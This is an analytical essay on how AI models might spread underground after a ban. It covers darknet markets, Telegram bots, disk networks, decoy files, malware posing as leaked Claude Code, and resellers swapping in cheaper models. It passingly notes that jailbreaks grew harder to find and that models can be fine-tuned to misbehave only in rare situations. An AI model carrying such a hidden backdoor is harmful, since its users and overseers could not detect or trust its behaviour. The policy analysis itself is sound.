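Forum users mostly chose mainstream products. When jailbreaks became harder to find after late 2024, some users began running open-weight models on their own machines, but found them slower and less useful, with heavy hardware requirements. A second sample, which runs to July 2026, shows that Claude was widely used for ordinary programming and that more sellers were offering fake Claude access. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that buyers of resold access can also receive a cheaper model than the one they paid for.

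*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the darknet forum Dread, also found little interest in using AI to carry out fraud. In the two stages where fraudsters commit the fraud and extract the money, only 8 of more than 1,000 recorded events involved AI. Most of the talk about AI concerned the earlier stage of acquiring tools and skills.

If this pattern continued after a ban, cybercriminals would be a smaller market for prohibited models than headlines suggest, because lawful models already do most of what they want. Demand could grow if safeguards on lawful models became much harder to bypass while the best prohibited models became much more capable. Public forums also reveal little about professional gangs, which have more money and more reason to keep their methods secret.

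### How large the markets are

Darknet markets are large enough to support a trade in AI services, but drugs have always brought in most of the money. "Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem" (Kyle Soska and Nicolas Christin, 2015) tracked 16 markets from 2013 to 2015 and estimated their total sales at $300,000 to $500,000 on a typical day. About 70 per cent of vendors never sold more than $1,000, while about 2 per cent sold more than $100,000. ElBahrawy and colleagues traced $1.99 billion in Bitcoin payments made to 31 markets between 2011 and 2019.

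The trade has survived since then. CybersecAsia's *US$2.6bn of crypto funds were poured into the Dark Web in 2025* (2026) reports one analytics firm's estimate. Another firm, TRM Labs, found that cryptocurrency flows linked to darknet markets rose by 20 per cent in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*. Transparency International U.S. (2026) warns that private firms' estimates of illicit cryptocurrency use indicate the direction of change but aren't definitive. These estimates also measure money flows, so they aren't directly comparable with older estimates of drug sales.

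Digital goods have been a small part of darknet market sales. In "Plug and Prey?", Rolf van Wegberg and colleagues (2018) examined cybercrime goods and services on eight markets and estimated their total revenue at no less than $15 million between 2011 and 2017. This estimate is deliberately low, but still less than a hundredth of the Bitcoin total over a similar period. They also found that many of the things a cybercriminal might want to buy were rarely for sale.

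AI services have earned even less. At its 2023 rate, WormGPT would have taken in about $190,000 a year. A hundred services of that size would earn $19 million, less than 1 per cent of the 2025 estimate for darknet markets. Hosted access to a prohibited model might attract many more customers, but sellers would have to create a market that hardly exists now.

### What happens when a market closes

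Closing a darknet market usually moves the trade elsewhere. ElBahrawy and colleagues followed 24 unexpected closures using Bitcoin records. Total trading fell after each one and recovered in nine days on average, with a median of three. Within five days, 85 per cent of the regular customers and vendors whom the researchers expected to be active were trading on another market. Two-thirds of those who moved went to the same market, usually the one with the most trade.

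The users who moved traded more heavily, with a median volume of $3,883, compared with $387 for those who did not move. Some light users would have left anyway, since 38 per cent of all users in the data made only one transaction, but closures seem to have driven others away. The futility argument therefore fits the trading volume well, while the friction argument better fits the number of users. Chainalysis, a company that sells Bitcoin tracing, supplied the data and employed several of the paper's authors. The data exclude payments in cryptocurrencies other than Bitcoin.

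Police raids have had little effect on drug prices. David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni (2017) studied Operation Onymous, which closed several markets in November 2014. Many dealers stopped selling soon after, but the effects were temporary and prices did not rise. According to the risks-and-prices theory, dealers who felt in greater danger should have charged more. Those who stayed may have regarded the raid as a single event that didn't change their own chance of arrest.

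Abacus, one of the two darknet markets where Lin, Liao and colleagues had found AI services in 2023, closed in July 2025. Users seem to have moved elsewhere, as they usually do after a closure, and a rival called TorZon grew, according to *from fentanyl to fraud on chain activity highlights illicit market evolution*. This is a weak source because it is a second-hand summary of a Chainalysis post.

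Operation Bayonet, in 2017, is the best evidence that police can damage trust as well as close a website. Dutch police secretly took over the market Hansa and ran it for almost a month. Meanwhile, American authorities shut its larger rival, AlphaBay, and many AlphaBay users moved to Hansa, where the police were recording messages and delivery addresses. "Lost in the Dream?" (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) examined vendors who then moved to a third market, Dream Market. Vendors from Hansa were more likely than those from AlphaBay to start again under a new identity, which meant giving up the reputation they had built.

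Bayonet did not end the trade. In ElBahrawy and colleagues' data, total volume began to decline only at the end of 2018, more than a year later. Vendors could rebuild their reputations because drug users kept coming back. Sellers of AI services would have less reason to expect their customers to return, since those customers can often use a lawful model or a free file instead. Nobody has tested this expectation, because the well-known services of 2023 closed or faded without a comparable police operation.

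A similar operation against a prohibited AI service could damage trust more than Bayonet did. The operator of a hosted model can read everything customers ask it, including plans for a crime, and Hughes and colleagues point out that police could already watch users through mainstream chatbots. One publicised case of a service secretly run by the police would make customers suspicious of all the others. Some would stop using prohibited models, but those with good enough hardware could run models locally, where the police can't watch them in this way.

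## Encrypted messaging and offline media

BitTorrent and darknet markets let strangers deal with each other. People could also pass prohibited models to friends, or to friends of friends, through messaging apps or by handing over a disk. A message can reach thousands of people within seconds, but it goes through the servers of a company that governments can pressure. Handing over a disk avoids involving a company, but someone has to carry the disk to the recipient.

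### Who can read what

Anyone, including the police, can find a public channel on Telegram, a messaging app that many illegal traders use, and read every post. Subscribers can't see who else subscribes, but Telegram can see the full list.

A private group admits only people with an invitation, which keeps out search engines and casual visitors. Every member can still read and copy what the others post, so a single informer can expose all of it. Telegram can also read messages in private groups because it holds the encryption keys.

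End-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from reading its users' messages, even under a court order, because only the recipients' devices can unscramble what the sender's device has scrambled. The company may still know who wrote to whom and when. Encryption also doesn't protect against a recipient who talks to the police, or against officers who get into somebody's phone. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt both group and private conversations this way, while Telegram does so only in "secret chats" between two people.

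An underground network that wants new members has to give up much of this protection, because a group that admits thousands of strangers will also admit police officers.

Telegram now gives the police more user data than it used to. French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024, and prosecutors accused him of complicity in crimes committed through the app. The next month, Telegram announced that it would give the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules to authorities with a valid legal request. Its earlier policy had mentioned only terrorism suspects. According to Telegram figures that 404 Media reported in January 2025, the company answered 14 American requests covering 108 users in the first nine months of 2024, and about 900 requests covering 2,253 users in the whole year. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, judged in May 2025 that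 Telegram's moderation had improved markedly but that the change might not last.

### Announcements, small files and bots

The simplest use of a messaging app is to announce where a file is. A torrent or IPFS identifier fits in a short message, so a channel can serve as an index. Its owner can post a new address when the old one stops working. The Civitai archivists organised their work on Discord in much the same way, although the models were on Hugging Face.

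People also send files directly. In a six-week study of Spanish and Italian Telegram groups between December 2025 and February 2026, the campaign group AI Forensics followed 16 channels where people traded intimate images of women without their consent. It found almost 25,000 active users and more than 80,000 files, mostly photos, according to The Star's *Researchers unmask trade in nude images on Telegram* (2026). Model weights are much larger than photos. Telegram has limited a single file to 2 GB, or 4 GB for paying users. Either limit is plenty for the small files of fine-tuning changes used with image models, and 4 GB is just about enough for a 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters. A 500 GB model would have to be split into at least 125 files, so people would probably use messaging only to share where to find the largest models.

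Messaging apps also support bots, which are automated accounts that people can message as they would a person. When a user sends a bot text or a picture, Telegram forwards it to a server that the bot's operator controls. The server runs a model or passes the request to a larger service, then returns the result in the chat. The user needs only a phone and never receives the weights. Criminal AI services already sell this kind of hosted access, and a bot lets them offer it inside an app their customers already have.

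Some developers have connected uncensored models to Telegram. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, 110 mention Telegram. These 110 offer uncensored chat, sexual role-play and cybersecurity tools to people without technical skills. The study counted published code, not running bots, so it can't show how many people use them.

### The audiences of image-abuse bots

Audience figures are available for bots that turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. In 2024, WIRED identified at least 50 Telegram bots that claimed to make explicit images or videos, and the monthly user numbers they displayed added up to more than 4 million. Jarvis, in *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, cites these figures and describes one bot that displayed almost 60,000 monthly users in June 2026. In a separate count, WIRED found more than 1.4 million accounts signed up to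 39 bots and channels, according to Indicator's *Misleading video turns Italy PM into unlikely anti-American icon*.

The two WIRED totals don't show that the audience shrank, because they cover different sets of bots and one counts monthly use while the other counts accounts. Both may also count the same person once for each bot they use. Even if the average user appeared four times in the 2024 total, a million people would have used such bots each month. That is probably far more than would set up an image model on their own computers, so bots could bring a prohibited model to people who would otherwise never have used one.

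Jarvis, an investigator at the British non-profit CIR, found that many of the Telegram bots he studied had serial numbers in their names, such as 34, 35 and 36, which suggests that operators kept replacing bots that Telegram removed. Some bots directed users to a permanent website that would point them to the next bot. Visitors in Britain could not open many of these websites directly, but a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country, opened the website in every case he tested. The bots also stayed available on Telegram.

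Removing a bot does little because the model often runs elsewhere and the operator still has the payment system and a way to reach customers, which are all hard to rebuild. Jarvis thinks some operators are only resellers who collect payment on Telegram and pass each request to a larger service. Apparently separate bots had the same menus, prices and error messages, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

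A bot running a large prohibited language model would be more exposed. Its operator would need expensive chips, and few suppliers would risk providing them, so closing one supplier might disable many bots at once. Jarvis recommends that investigators trace suppliers and payments as well as reporting individual bots. He did his research in June 2026, and Britain's ban on supplying such tools began on 29 June, so his findings don't show how operators respond to that law.

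### What happened when Telegram closed its largest markets

Telegram has also hosted markets that handle far more money than the darknet drug trade. Huione Guarantee and Xinbi Guarantee connected fraudsters in Southeast Asia with money launderers and other suppliers. Lawfare explains that administrators vetted merchants and held payments in escrow, while bots monitored transactions. The two markets together handled over $35 billion, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026).

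Telegram shut both Huione and Xinbi in May 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* reports that Huione had apparently prepared by buying 30 per cent of another market, Tudou Guarantee, the previous December. Huione encouraged its merchants to move there. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes the closure as closer to a rebranding and puts Tudou's later business at $14.6 billion. The Hacker News cites a lower estimate of over $12 billion from Elliptic, which traces cryptocurrency. Xinbi seems to have recovered as well. Schneier's *Telegram Hosting World’s Largest Darknet Market* (January 2026) quotes a WIRED article that still listed it among markets of "immense scale".

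Tudou's public Telegram groups stopped trading that same month, after governments had acted against the people behind the fraud business. Britain and the United States had sanctioned Prince Group, which they accused of using forced labour in Cambodian scam compounds, and Cambodian and Chinese authorities made a joint arrest on 6 January. RUSI attributes the closure to pressure from Chinese police. Tudou's gambling business was still running when The Hacker News reported the closure.

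When Telegram removed the markets, the trade moved to other channels on the same app. Sanctions and arrests seem to have hindered it more than the removals did. People who share AI models for free would have less reason to rebuild after each removal than the money launderers, who had billions of dollars at stake and customers who needed them every day. The case also suggests that sellers prefer a convenient app to an anonymous one as long as the app's owner lets them stay.

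### EncroChat and Anom

Some criminals paid for more secrecy than ordinary apps offer. The police broke into one of the services they used and secretly ran another.

EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging to about 60,000 users, many of them drug traffickers. French police found its servers in France and, from April 2020, used them to install software that collected messages from the phones. They didn't need to break the encryption, because a phone has to show its owner the readable text. The company noticed in June and told users to throw their phones away, but by then the police had more than two months of conversations. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported in June 2023 that the operation had led to 6,558 arrests worldwide.

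Anom was an encrypted phone service that the police controlled almost from the start. The FBI worked with a developer to create it, and distributors whom criminals trusted sold it to their contacts. Each phone secretly sent an extra copy of every message, which investigators could decrypt. When the police ended the operation in June 2021, Europol announced more than 800 arrests. The service had supplied over 12,000 phones, and the police had collected 27 million messages.

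Police made about 11 arrests for every 100 EncroChat users and 7 for every 100 Anom phones, though some of the people arrested may never have owned a phone on either service. Both services had many customers whom the police already wanted for crimes with long sentences. Police would be less willing to put the same effort into pursuing people who keep an old language model.

An underground network is vulnerable when everyone relies on one service. A single weakness has exposed people in many countries, including those who had been careful. A messaging service built especially for prohibited models would be an attractive target because nearly all its users would be suspects. Police would find it harder to justify copying everyone's messages on an app like Signal, which millions of people use lawfully, so they would probably rely on informers and seized phones instead.

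### How much a disk can carry

A 20-terabyte (TB) hard disk is about the size of a paperback book. It holds 40 models of 500 GB or 5,000 of 4 GB. If one person hands such a disk to another every day, the average rate of transfer is:

20 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.85 billion bits per second

That is 1.85 gigabits per second, more than 90 times as fast as a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Someone who wants to keep the collection must copy it before giving it away, which takes most of a day at 250 megabytes per second, a typical write speed for a large disk.

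| Method | 4 GB model | 500 GB model | Full 20 TB disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload at 20 Mbit/s | 27 minutes | 56 hours | 93 days |
| Upload at 1,000 Mbit/s | 32 seconds | 67 minutes | 44 hours |
| Copy to another disk | 16 seconds | 33 minutes | 22 hours |

Downloading a small model is usually faster than carrying it across town on a disk. A disk makes sense for someone who wants a very large model or a whole collection, has a slow connection, or doesn't want anyone to see the download.

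### El Paquete Semanal

Cuba has shown that people can distribute digital media across a whole country by hand. *El Paquete Semanal* ("the weekly package") is a collection of about 1 TB of films, series, music, apps, news and classified advertisements that Cubans copy from disk to disk. *El Paquete Semanal*, by Dye, Nemer and colleagues, draws on interviews with 53 people in Havana between December 2015 and July 2017, including one of the compilers and 16 distributors. The Pulitzer Center's *Cuba* (2017) follows the trade from the studios to customers' homes.

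Three studios compile the package. Their staff record satellite television and collect downloads, on disks and memory sticks, from people with better internet access, some of them at universities and government agencies. The studios sort the files, remove anything likely to upset the government and sell the week's edition to distributors for about 5 convertible pesos (about US$5 at the time). Couriers take it to the provinces. One studio member flew to Santiago de Cuba every week with the new edition, and bus and taxi drivers carried copies elsewhere.

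The distributors sell to the public for about 2 to 5 pesos, from shops in their front rooms or on delivery rounds. Many customers buy only a few series on a memory stick. One deliveryman in the Pulitzer Center's account lent each customer a disk for 24 hours. Friends and colleagues often copied the material without paying.

Estimates of the audience vary. Dye and colleagues give about 3 million people, while the Pulitzer Center says about half the population, which would be over 5 million. Recio Jiménez, in *The perfect package?*, gives 600,000 weekly subscribers, which fits the 3 million if each subscription serves five people. It also fits the Pulitzer Center's estimate of at least $1.5 million in weekly revenue, or $2.50 per subscriber. That revenue comes to $33 a week for each of the 45,000 people who the Pulitzer Center says work in the trade, close to the $40 that the deliveryman and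 his partner each earned. The estimates are consistent, though they may not be independent.

One studio had about 40 paying clients but reached as many as 2 million people, or 50,000 per client. If everyone who receives a copy passes it to ten others, each client's copy reaches more than 50,000 people within five handovers.

The government could have made this trade much harder but chose not to. A Havana detective told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that nobody would arrest a buyer, and one of the studios was licensed to sell CDs and paid taxes. Köhn (2019) found in *Unpacking El Paquete* that the state largely tolerated the package as long as the compilers left out openly political material. The state also produces a free rival, *Mochila* ("backpack"), which its computer clubs were still updating weekly in 2026, according to Tiempo21's *Mochila, entretenimiento digital en Las Tunas* (2026).

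El Paquete is a limited guide to what would happen under a ban, because its compilers kept the state's tolerance by removing what the state most disliked. A similar network that wanted to stay open would probably leave out prohibited models. Pornography, which the compilers also exclude, circulates separately on DVDs and memory sticks. A prohibited model could spread the same way, but without El Paquete's shops and weekly schedule.

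Hand copying has outlasted the extreme lack of internet access that created it. About 70 per cent of Cubans now use the internet, according to the Internet Society's *Cuba*, but Salinas's *Cuban Woman's Request for Survival Reality Show Sparks Laughter in USB Shop* (2026) describes a shop still copying series onto customers' memory sticks in August 2026. Slow connections are one likely reason. 14ymedio's *Los cubanos necesitan 58 horas para descargar GTA VI* (2026) reports that a 210 GB video game would take more than 58 hours to download at Cuba's average home speed, even without the power cuts, which average 20 hours a day. At that speed, about 8 Mbit/s, a 1 TB edition of El Paquete would take over 11 days, so the next edition would come out before the download finished.

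### USB drives in North Korea

North Korea is a better test of whether people keep copying by hand when the state punishes them severely. PBS NewsHour's *How media smuggling took hold in North Korea* (2016) describes how defectors in South Korea load films and series onto USB drives and smuggle them into the North, where people pass them around. Foreign donors pay for some of this. NK Insider's *Report on HRF-Supported USB Distribution into North Korea in May* covers one delivery supported by the Human Rights Foundation, an American charity. Most of the 200 defectors in a survey had obtained foreign videos from friends and family, according to Daily NK's *UMG releases 200-person survey on North Korea’s shifting media landscape*.

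People who fled North Korea between 2012 and 2020 told Amnesty International that watching banned media was widespread despite the risk of extreme punishment, including execution, and that money could often buy a lighter penalty. One woman quoted in *North Korea* (2026) said that people without savings sold their houses to pay the $5,000 or $10,000 needed to get out of a re-education camp.

In a 2022 telephone survey of 50 people inside North Korea, 49 had watched foreign content and three in four watched it at least once a month, according to The Asia Business Daily's *96% of North Korean Residents Have Watched Korean Dramas or Movies*. The Korea Times' *North Koreans still watching South Korean media despite brutal crackdown* (2023) appears to report the same survey but gives 96 per cent for foreign content, probably because it used the figure for South Korean dramas and films. CSIS, an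 American think tank, found that 33 of the 36 people it questioned inside North Korea watched or listened to foreign media at least monthly.

These samples are tiny and far from random. Someone who will discuss a serious crime with a foreign organisation is probably less afraid, and better connected to the outside world, than the average North Korean. Surveys of escapees are larger. InterMedia (2017), for example, drew on a survey of 350 refugees, defectors and travellers. But people who leave may also have seen more foreign media than those who stay. If 90 per cent of escapees had seen such media, and seeing it made a person three times as likely to escape, the figure for the whole population would be 75 per cent.

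The questions also group heavy users with people who have seen one film. In a survey of 149 escapees cited by CSIS, 59 had often been exposed to South Korean media, 69 only once or twice, and 21 never. The question also covered radio, so it doesn't measure the use of USB drives alone. Gyuri Kang, who left in 2023, told a panel that she had watched broadcasts that the South Korean government beamed across the border, according to 38 North's *The Importance of Foreign Information Access in North Korea* (2025).

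Even allowing generously for these problems, many North Koreans have broken the law to watch foreign films. This doesn't show that as many people elsewhere would break the law to use an old AI model. A film fits on a cheap USB stick and plays on a small battery-powered player, while a large model needs a powerful computer. North Koreans also have no lawful substitute for foreign drama, whereas most people under a ban on certain models could still use others.

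North Korea has also tried to control the devices. Florian Grunow, Niklaus Schiess and Manuel Lubetzki reported in 2016 that Woolim, a North Korean tablet they had examined, would open only files signed by the government or created on the same tablet. A similar check on computers could stop a prohibited model from running even after someone had received it. Democracies would find this hard to impose on general-purpose computers, and people could still run prohibited models on older machines.

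### Speed, reach and exposure

Messaging makes it much easier to find new recipients than passing disks by hand. A channel owner can tell 25,000 subscribers about a model in one post, while someone with a disk has to find a willing recipient each time. Suppose each person with a copy passes the model by hand to an average of R new people. If R is below 1, each original copy eventually reaches an average of 1 ÷ (1 − R) people, including its first owner, or five people when R is 0.8. If R is above 1, the number of holders can keep growing until people run out of contacts who want the model.

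A small change in fear can therefore greatly affect how far a model spreads by hand. If prosecutions make people drop a third of their handovers, R might fall from 1.2 to 0.8, and a model that was spreading through the population would reach only a few people around each original holder. In a messaging channel, the owner might lose a third of the subscribers to the same fear but could still reach the rest as easily as before.

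Disks expose fewer people at a time than messaging channels do. The police can get a channel's membership from Telegram or from a seized phone, and old messages may show what each person did. Someone who passes on disks needs to know only their supplier and their recipient. A Havana distributor told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that even he wasn't sure where his files came from. But someone the police stop with a 20 TB disk may be carrying a complete collection, which would be strong evidence under a possession ban.

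Members of a large encrypted channel have to trust an administrator most of them have never met, and they are all at risk if that person is a police officer. People who exchange disks rely on friends, who may also betray them, but each betrayal exposes fewer people. Recipients also have to trust that the giver is right about what the files are. Many people would probably combine the two methods, arranging a meeting by encrypted message and handing over the disk in person.

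### Preserving old models and spreading new ones

A disk in a drawer preserves a model without an internet connection or a seeder, and it attracts no attention. Disks fail and owners throw them away, but a few extra copies make up for this. A disk with a 5 per cent chance of being lost each year has a 77 per cent chance of surviving five years. If three such disks are in different homes and their losses are independent, the chance of losing all three in that time is about 1 per cent.

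Offline distribution can preserve models only if people keep old files. El Paquete is a poor archive despite its millions of users, because distributors delete most of each edition to make room for the next. An underground network would need at least a few collectors willing to use their disk space to keep complete collections.

New models are a harder problem because every update has to make the whole journey again. Suppose a chain has k handovers, with an average wait of w days before each, and each holder passes the update on with probability q. Then:

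average delay = k × w

chance that the update reaches the end = q^k

If an update passes through five handovers between friends who meet once a week, and each handover has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, the update takes about 35 days to arrive and reaches the end of only 33 per cent of chains. With paid couriers who hand over the disk every day and fail 2 per cent of the time, it would arrive in five days and reach the end of 90 per cent of chains. This helps explain why El Paquete needed wages, shops and a fixed schedule to stay current.

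A five-week delay would matter a good deal under a national ban, because foreign developers would keep publishing better models. Many people would look for a foreign website instead of waiting for a disk. Under a treaty that had stopped most new releases, the delay would matter less because the collection would hardly change. Corrections would still arrive late, including warnings that a file already in circulation was malicious.

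## How users tell real files from fakes

Someone who gets a prohibited model from a stranger has to judge whether the file is labelled correctly. Today, hubs such as Hugging Face provide most of the information needed to do this. Visitors can see which organisation runs an account, when each file last changed, the results of an automatic malware scan and other users' complaints. If a ban cleared the hubs, this information would disappear with the files. Newcomers would miss it most, because they don't yet know anyone to ask.

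A damaged file is usually easy to recognise, since the model won't load or writes nonsense. Mislabelling is harder to notice, because an uploader can give a small old model the name of a large new one, and a user who has never run the real one may not suspect anything. Malicious files are the most dangerous. Some older formats for weights can contain code that runs when the user loads the file. Newer formats hold only numbers, but people often download weights together with an installer, which can contain malicious code. Someone could also fine-tune a model to misbehave only in rare situations, and ordinary use wouldn't reveal the change.

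### What a hash proves

Two files with the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256 are identical for all practical purposes, because nobody knows how to make two different files that match. But a match doesn't show that the original was safe, or that whoever published the hash named the file honestly.

Users could still check files against hashes published before a ban. Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 hash for each large file it hosts. Each hash is 32 bytes, so a list for a million files would take up only 32 megabytes. A newcomer would still have to trust whoever supplied the list, but could compare lists saved by people who don't know each other.

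Models made after the ban would have no such record. Someone who holds the original weights can often check a quantized copy by repeating the conversion with the same software and settings. This doesn't work for fine-tuning, which other people can rarely reproduce exactly. The maker of a new variant can sign it with a secret cryptographic key to show that it comes from the same person as earlier files signed with that key. Users would still have to decide whether to trust that person.

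Hashes were harder for music sharers to use because songs had no official file. People copied songs from CDs and typed in their own labels, so one popular song could exist in almost 50,000 versions, each with a different hash. Developers of open-weight models publish an official set of files, so a short list of hashes is far more useful. But with variants and repackaged copies, users would face much the same confusion as music sharers did.

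### Fake songs on KaZaA

Record companies hired firms such as Overpeer to flood file-sharing networks with unusable files labelled as new songs. Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2005), in *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems*, measured the result on KaZaA, then the most popular of these networks. Between 20,000 and 30,000 users' computers kept indexes of what other users were sharing. The researchers' program could query most of these within an hour, and in May 2004 it spent a day collecting the listed copies of seven chart songs. They counted a version as fake if it wouldn't play or its length differed from the CD's by more than 10 per cent.

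| Song | Copies found | Fake, all copies | Fake, copies with a good rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Band | 1,816,663 | 76.8% | 52% |
| Naughty Girl | 631,387 | 68.9% | 49% |
| Tipsy | 853,688 | 60.8% | 17% |
| Toxic | 650,529 | 51.7% | 2% |
| Where Is the Love? | 448,987 | 37.6% | 4% |
| Hey Ya | 734,108 | 36.9% | 21% |
| Ocean Avenue | 174,106 | 19.0% | 7% |

These shares are slightly too low. When the researchers listened to the versions of two songs that had passed their test, they found that 7 to 8 per cent of those were fake too. Fakes of older music were much rarer. For three of five old hits, less than 2 per cent of copies were fake, probably because record companies saw little reason to pay for decoys of songs that no longer sold well. A government would likewise concentrate its decoys on the few models it feared most.

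KaZaA let users rate files, but for each of the seven songs, fewer than 2 per cent of copies had a rating. Liang and colleagues concluded that the system was largely ineffective and that the decoy firms were rating their own fakes. But in their data, well-rated copies of each song were fake less often than average, so the ratings contained some information, although too few people supplied them.

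Decoys would waste more of a user's time with models than they did with songs. If a share f of the copies is fake and a user picks at random, then:

average number of downloads needed = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

At the rate for "My Band", finding a genuine copy would take 4.3 downloads. A 500 GB model takes 5.6 hours to download at 200 Mbit/s, so the search would take about a day. Careful users would find one faster, because weights in the common formats begin with a list of the model's parts and their sizes, which exposes a crude fake within the first few megabytes. People are also likely to delete a huge file that doesn't work, so broken decoys would spread less than they did on KaZaA. A working model that someone has secretly altered could spread much further than a broken decoy.

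### Why open search made decoys effective

Christin, Weigend and Chuang (2005), in *Content Availability, Pollution and Poisoning in File Sharing Peer-to-Peer Networks*, studied how many decoys it takes to hide a file. They used more than 50 computers in 18 countries to search four networks for 15 songs, films and programs that nobody seemed to be attacking. They then simulated the effect of adding decoys to the results for one song.

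Accidental faults did little harm. Most programs listed the file with the most copies first, and bad copies made by accident were all different, so they appeared at the bottom of the list. Even on KaZaA's network, where many files were bad, a user who tried the 30 most-copied results for one song had a good copy within 20 minutes.

Decoys that are all different also rank low in search results, so an attacker needs enough of them to push the real files off the list. Christin and colleagues estimated that this takes about 9,900 decoys for an item that normally returns 100 results, possibly at every indexing computer. If the attacker instead makes 30 to 40 decoys and shares about ten copies of each, the fakes reach the top with only 300 to 400 files per indexing computer. Users can defeat this with an outside service that lists known fakes, as one did for the eDonkey network, but a simple list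 can't keep up with an attacker who keeps replacing the decoys.

In the simulation, decoys displaced real files in the search results. The researchers gave no percentage for the fall in successful downloads and left users' behavior to later work. Their method suggests that rare models would be especially easy to hide, because ten copies of one decoy would outrank a genuine file that only three people share.

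Attackers then found a method that didn't require uploading any music. They filled the indexes with entries for files that didn't exist, and a single computer could add thousands of them for each song. If a user chose one, the program searched indefinitely. *The Index Poisoning Attack in P2P File Sharing Systems*, by Liang, Naoumov and Ross, reports that the method was widespread on two networks. Avoiding uploads would save an attacker much more bandwidth with a 500 GB model than with a song.

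Both methods worked because the indexes accepted whatever any computer advertised, without checking that the file existed or matched its title. BitTorrent has no built-in search, so its users rely on websites whose moderators can delete fakes and ban the accounts that post them. The hashes in a genuine torrent file also keep decoys out of the download.

A website that lets anyone post still attracts fakes. In the 2010 Pirate Bay sample that Cuevas and colleagues studied, publishers of decoys and malware accounted for roughly 30 per cent of files and 25 per cent of downloads. Princeton CITP's *Can P2P Nets Be Poisoned?*, a commentary on the simulation study, includes a guess that reputation systems would beat poisoning in the long run. That seems right for sites with active moderators, but those sites need people willing to moderate, and a criminal ban would make the work riskier.

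### Malware posing as leaked AI

Criminals also make fakes, and they benefit when people want something they can't get from the official source. Malware posing as the leaked Claude Code program appeared on GitHub within 24 hours of the March 2026 leak, according to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* (2026). The download installed one program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and another that let the criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

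The security software vendor Trend Micro found 104 repositories that were created in the week after the leak and matched related keywords, and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. Malicious pages appeared near the top of Google's results for phrases such as "leaked Claude Code source", so they may have attracted much more than 2 per cent of visitors.

The group had probably been running the same scheme since February under more than 25 software names, including WormGPT. When GitHub removed one of its accounts, it opened another under a new name. The archives were between 78 and 167 MB, large enough to look genuine.

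All this happened on a hub that scans files and removes malicious accounts. Announcing a ban would send many people searching for the prohibited model at once, and criminals could have fake copies ready within a day. Victims would be reluctant to report a theft that happened while they were breaking the law. People who only wanted to try the model might give up after one bad experience, or after hearing of one.

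### Access that can't be checked with a hash

Customers of a hosted service have no file to check. A similar trade exists in lawful AI, where resellers sell access to closed models such as GPT-5 in countries the developers don't serve. These resellers usually don't disclose where their answers come from. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. The researchers tested three of the services between September and December 2025.

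When the researchers bought access from Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82 per cent of questions on MedQA, a multiple-choice test based on the American medical licensing exam. The supposedly identical model from the three resellers averaged about 37 per cent.

They also tried to identify the models by asking set questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Of 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 failed this test. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. One reseller's GPT-5 mini looked like the full GPT-5, so not every mismatch was a downgrade. When the researchers tried the method on services they had set up themselves, it was right 96 per cent of the time.

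All three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test in Zhang and colleagues' study, so the study doesn't support the claim in *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* that the 37 per cent is an example of sellers substituting a cheaper model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but saved money by reducing how much it reasoned before answering. If they are right, a customer can get poor service even from a seller who is honest about the model's name.

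A quick trial may not reveal a substitute. One reseller's GPT-4o mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The two models score almost the same on graduate-level science questions (44.61 and 42.93 per cent), but the gap is much wider on competition mathematics (14.44 and 3.33 per cent). The researchers found no link between a reseller's price and the loss of accuracy, though 24 cases are too few to rule one out.

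Economists call a market where buyers can't recognise quality a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car. Buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't recognise, so honest sellers earn less than cheats and tend to leave. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. Some websites now test resellers for substitution. Several resellers use badges to claim they have passed a check, but customers can't verify the claim.

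Sellers of prohibited models would have at least as much opportunity to cheat, and buyers would no longer have an official service to compare against. Someone with the genuine weights of a prohibited open-weight model could still publish its answers to the same questions as a reference. Reviews and escrow on darknet markets would work against a seller who delivered nothing, but less well against one who delivered a plausible substitute.

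### Private communities and their curators

Liang and colleagues suggested that people could avoid fakes by downloading only from friends who check each file before sharing it, and perhaps from friends of those friends. Anyone who passed on a bad file would lose the others' trust. The researchers did not test this. Invitation-only groups could apply the same idea to models, with a curator who runs each new variant, publishes its hash and expels members who upload fakes.

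Such a group grows slowly. If it starts with 1,000 members and half its members each recruit one person a year, it takes about 17 years to reach a million. Faster recruitment means admitting people whom existing members hardly know. If each recruit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an informer, a group of 100 has a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one, a group of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance, and a group of 10,000 almost certainly contains one.

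The curators would be obvious targets. Liang and colleagues warned that a trusted database of genuine files could attract a legal attack, and the music-sharing service Napster collapsed almost as soon as a lawsuit shut down its central index. Police who arrested a curator could also keep the account running, as Dutch police did with the drug market Hansa, to record who asked for what and supply useless files under a trusted name. Members who later learned of this would doubt every variant the curator had approved.

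Arresting curators would most disrupt the exchange of new variants, which depends on someone other members trust to test them. It would do much less to stop people from checking models released before the ban, because anyone with an old list of hashes can do that alone. A government that wanted to slow the underground's improvement would therefore gain more from finding a few respected curators than from posting thousands of decoys.

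## What anti-piracy enforcement did to the number of users

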